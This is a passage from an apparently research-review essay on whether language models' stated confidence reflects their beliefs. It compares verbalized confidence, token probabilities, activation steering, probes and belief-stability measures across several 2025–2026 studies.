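*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) seems at first to count against direct questions. Kumaran had models answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer. The models learned only afterwards that they could either show the answer to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well each measure of confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model chose to show it.

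Verbalized confidence predicted whether the model would keep or withdraw its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran's score, like concordance, is the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, or that a kept answer had higher confidence than a withdrawn one. The score for the model's choice was 0.16 higher than the score for correctness, averaged over eight models and several tests. The two scores were about equal for token probabilities that had been adjusted to match accuracy on other questions.

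We should expect some of this gap. If a model withdraws every answer with a confidence below 70%, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly, even if some of its confident answers are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbalized confidence that token probabilities could account for, and the part of token probabilities that verbalized confidence could account for. The table gives the median scores for four models answering without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B.

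| Measure of confidence | Score for correctness | Score for the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| What is left of verbalized confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| What is left of token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of verbalized confidence still predicted the choice but no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran concludes that verbalized confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, beyond any evidence that the answer is true.

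However, a sincere false belief would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, states high confidence in its answer, and stands by it. Its confidence then predicts its choice but not whether the answer is correct. A person who misremembered the date would do the same, and we would call them mistaken rather than insincere. The analysis measures evidence by its relation to the right answer, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from a readiness to commit that has nothing to do with belief.

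These results favour token probabilities for finding out whether an answer is right, at least for models that answer at once. Verbalized confidence has some support as a measure of what guides the model's choices, because it predicts whether the model will withdraw an answer. But that is only one kind of choice, and a cautious style could affect both the rating and the decision to withdraw. An experimenter could separate caution from belief by also offering the model a bet against its own answer. A model that gives its answer a 30% chance of being right should take that bet at even odds, while a model that is merely reluctant to commit might refuse to bet either way.

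Token probabilities are harder to use with models that reason first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes its final letter. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Where both measures were available, verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Verbalized confidence still predicted the models' choices better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

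This problem is smaller in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, where the models judged events involving patients and Werewolf players and had no earlier answer of their own to stay consistent with. An experimenter who wants a model's belief about an event can likewise ask for the probability of the event itself, before the model has given an answer.

### What does a model's internal activity add?

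A model's stated confidence may predict its choice even if nothing related to that confidence caused the choice. Researchers can test for causation by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it works on a question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from March 2026, describes such an experiment with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a direction from low to high confidence.

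Without steering, the model abstained on 28% of new questions. Steering its activity towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability between answering and abstaining, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision.

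The direction came from comparing the model's confidence in an answer with its confidence in abstaining, so it could have pushed the model towards or away from abstaining without changing its confidence in the answer. Kumaran ran a cleaner test on Gemma 4 31B, using confidence ratings that the model gave before anyone mentioned abstaining. Even after Kumaran removed the part of the direction associated with token probabilities, steering towards low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. So activity related to verbalized confidence can affect what a model does.

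Neither measure of confidence captures all of this activity. In the March study, verbalized confidence and token probabilities were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and adding either one to the other improved predictions of abstention in all four models. In Kumaran's experiment, a probe that read Gemma 4's activity just after it answered predicted its later choice with a score of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for all the reported measures combined. The same activity predicted correctness with a score of only about 0.66.

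These results are slightly at odds with the finding that one latent number was enough to predict 16 kinds of answer. Differences between the tasks may explain this. When one number was enough, the models reasoned in writing about an outside event before each answer. In the March study, they usually had to choose an option in one or two tokens, and their separate confidence ratings may have drawn on different information.

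Internal activity can also yield probabilities for events, but these are not clearly better than the stated ones. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) used questions about dice, for which they knew the right answers. They trained a system to compress Gemma 2 9B's activity for each question into ten numbers, so that reversing the sign of one number and keeping the other nine the same would reproduce the activity for the opposite event. The log-odds of an event and its opposite differ only in sign, so they read this number as log-odds and converted it into a probability.

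On new questions, the sum of the stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the recovered probabilities. But some of this improvement is automatic, because the method assumes the rule used to test it. Dividing each stated probability by the sum of the pair removed the contradiction at least as well, without access to the model's internals. The recovered probabilities were about as accurate as the stated ones and correlated with them at 0.90. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the recovered number predicts or influences the model's decisions, so their results don't show that it is closer than the stated one to a belief the model uses.

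Even a probability that perfectly measured a belief's strength wouldn't show how firmly the model holds it. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) describe a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. To measure stability, they pair a belief P with each other statement x that the model doesn't reject, in the form "Given x, P". The belief's stability is the share of these pairings in which its probability stays above the model's threshold for believing something.

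Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the probability of a belief typically explained less than half of the variation in its stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models about beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. The probabilities came from probes trained on sentences that the researchers had labelled, so they may partly reflect what the probes learned from the labels. A belief that changes in response to relevant evidence is not defective. But a model can answer "95%" to two questions in fresh conversations and then revise one answer more than the other once a user objects, so an experimenter who wants to know whether a belief is stable should also ask again after a challenge.
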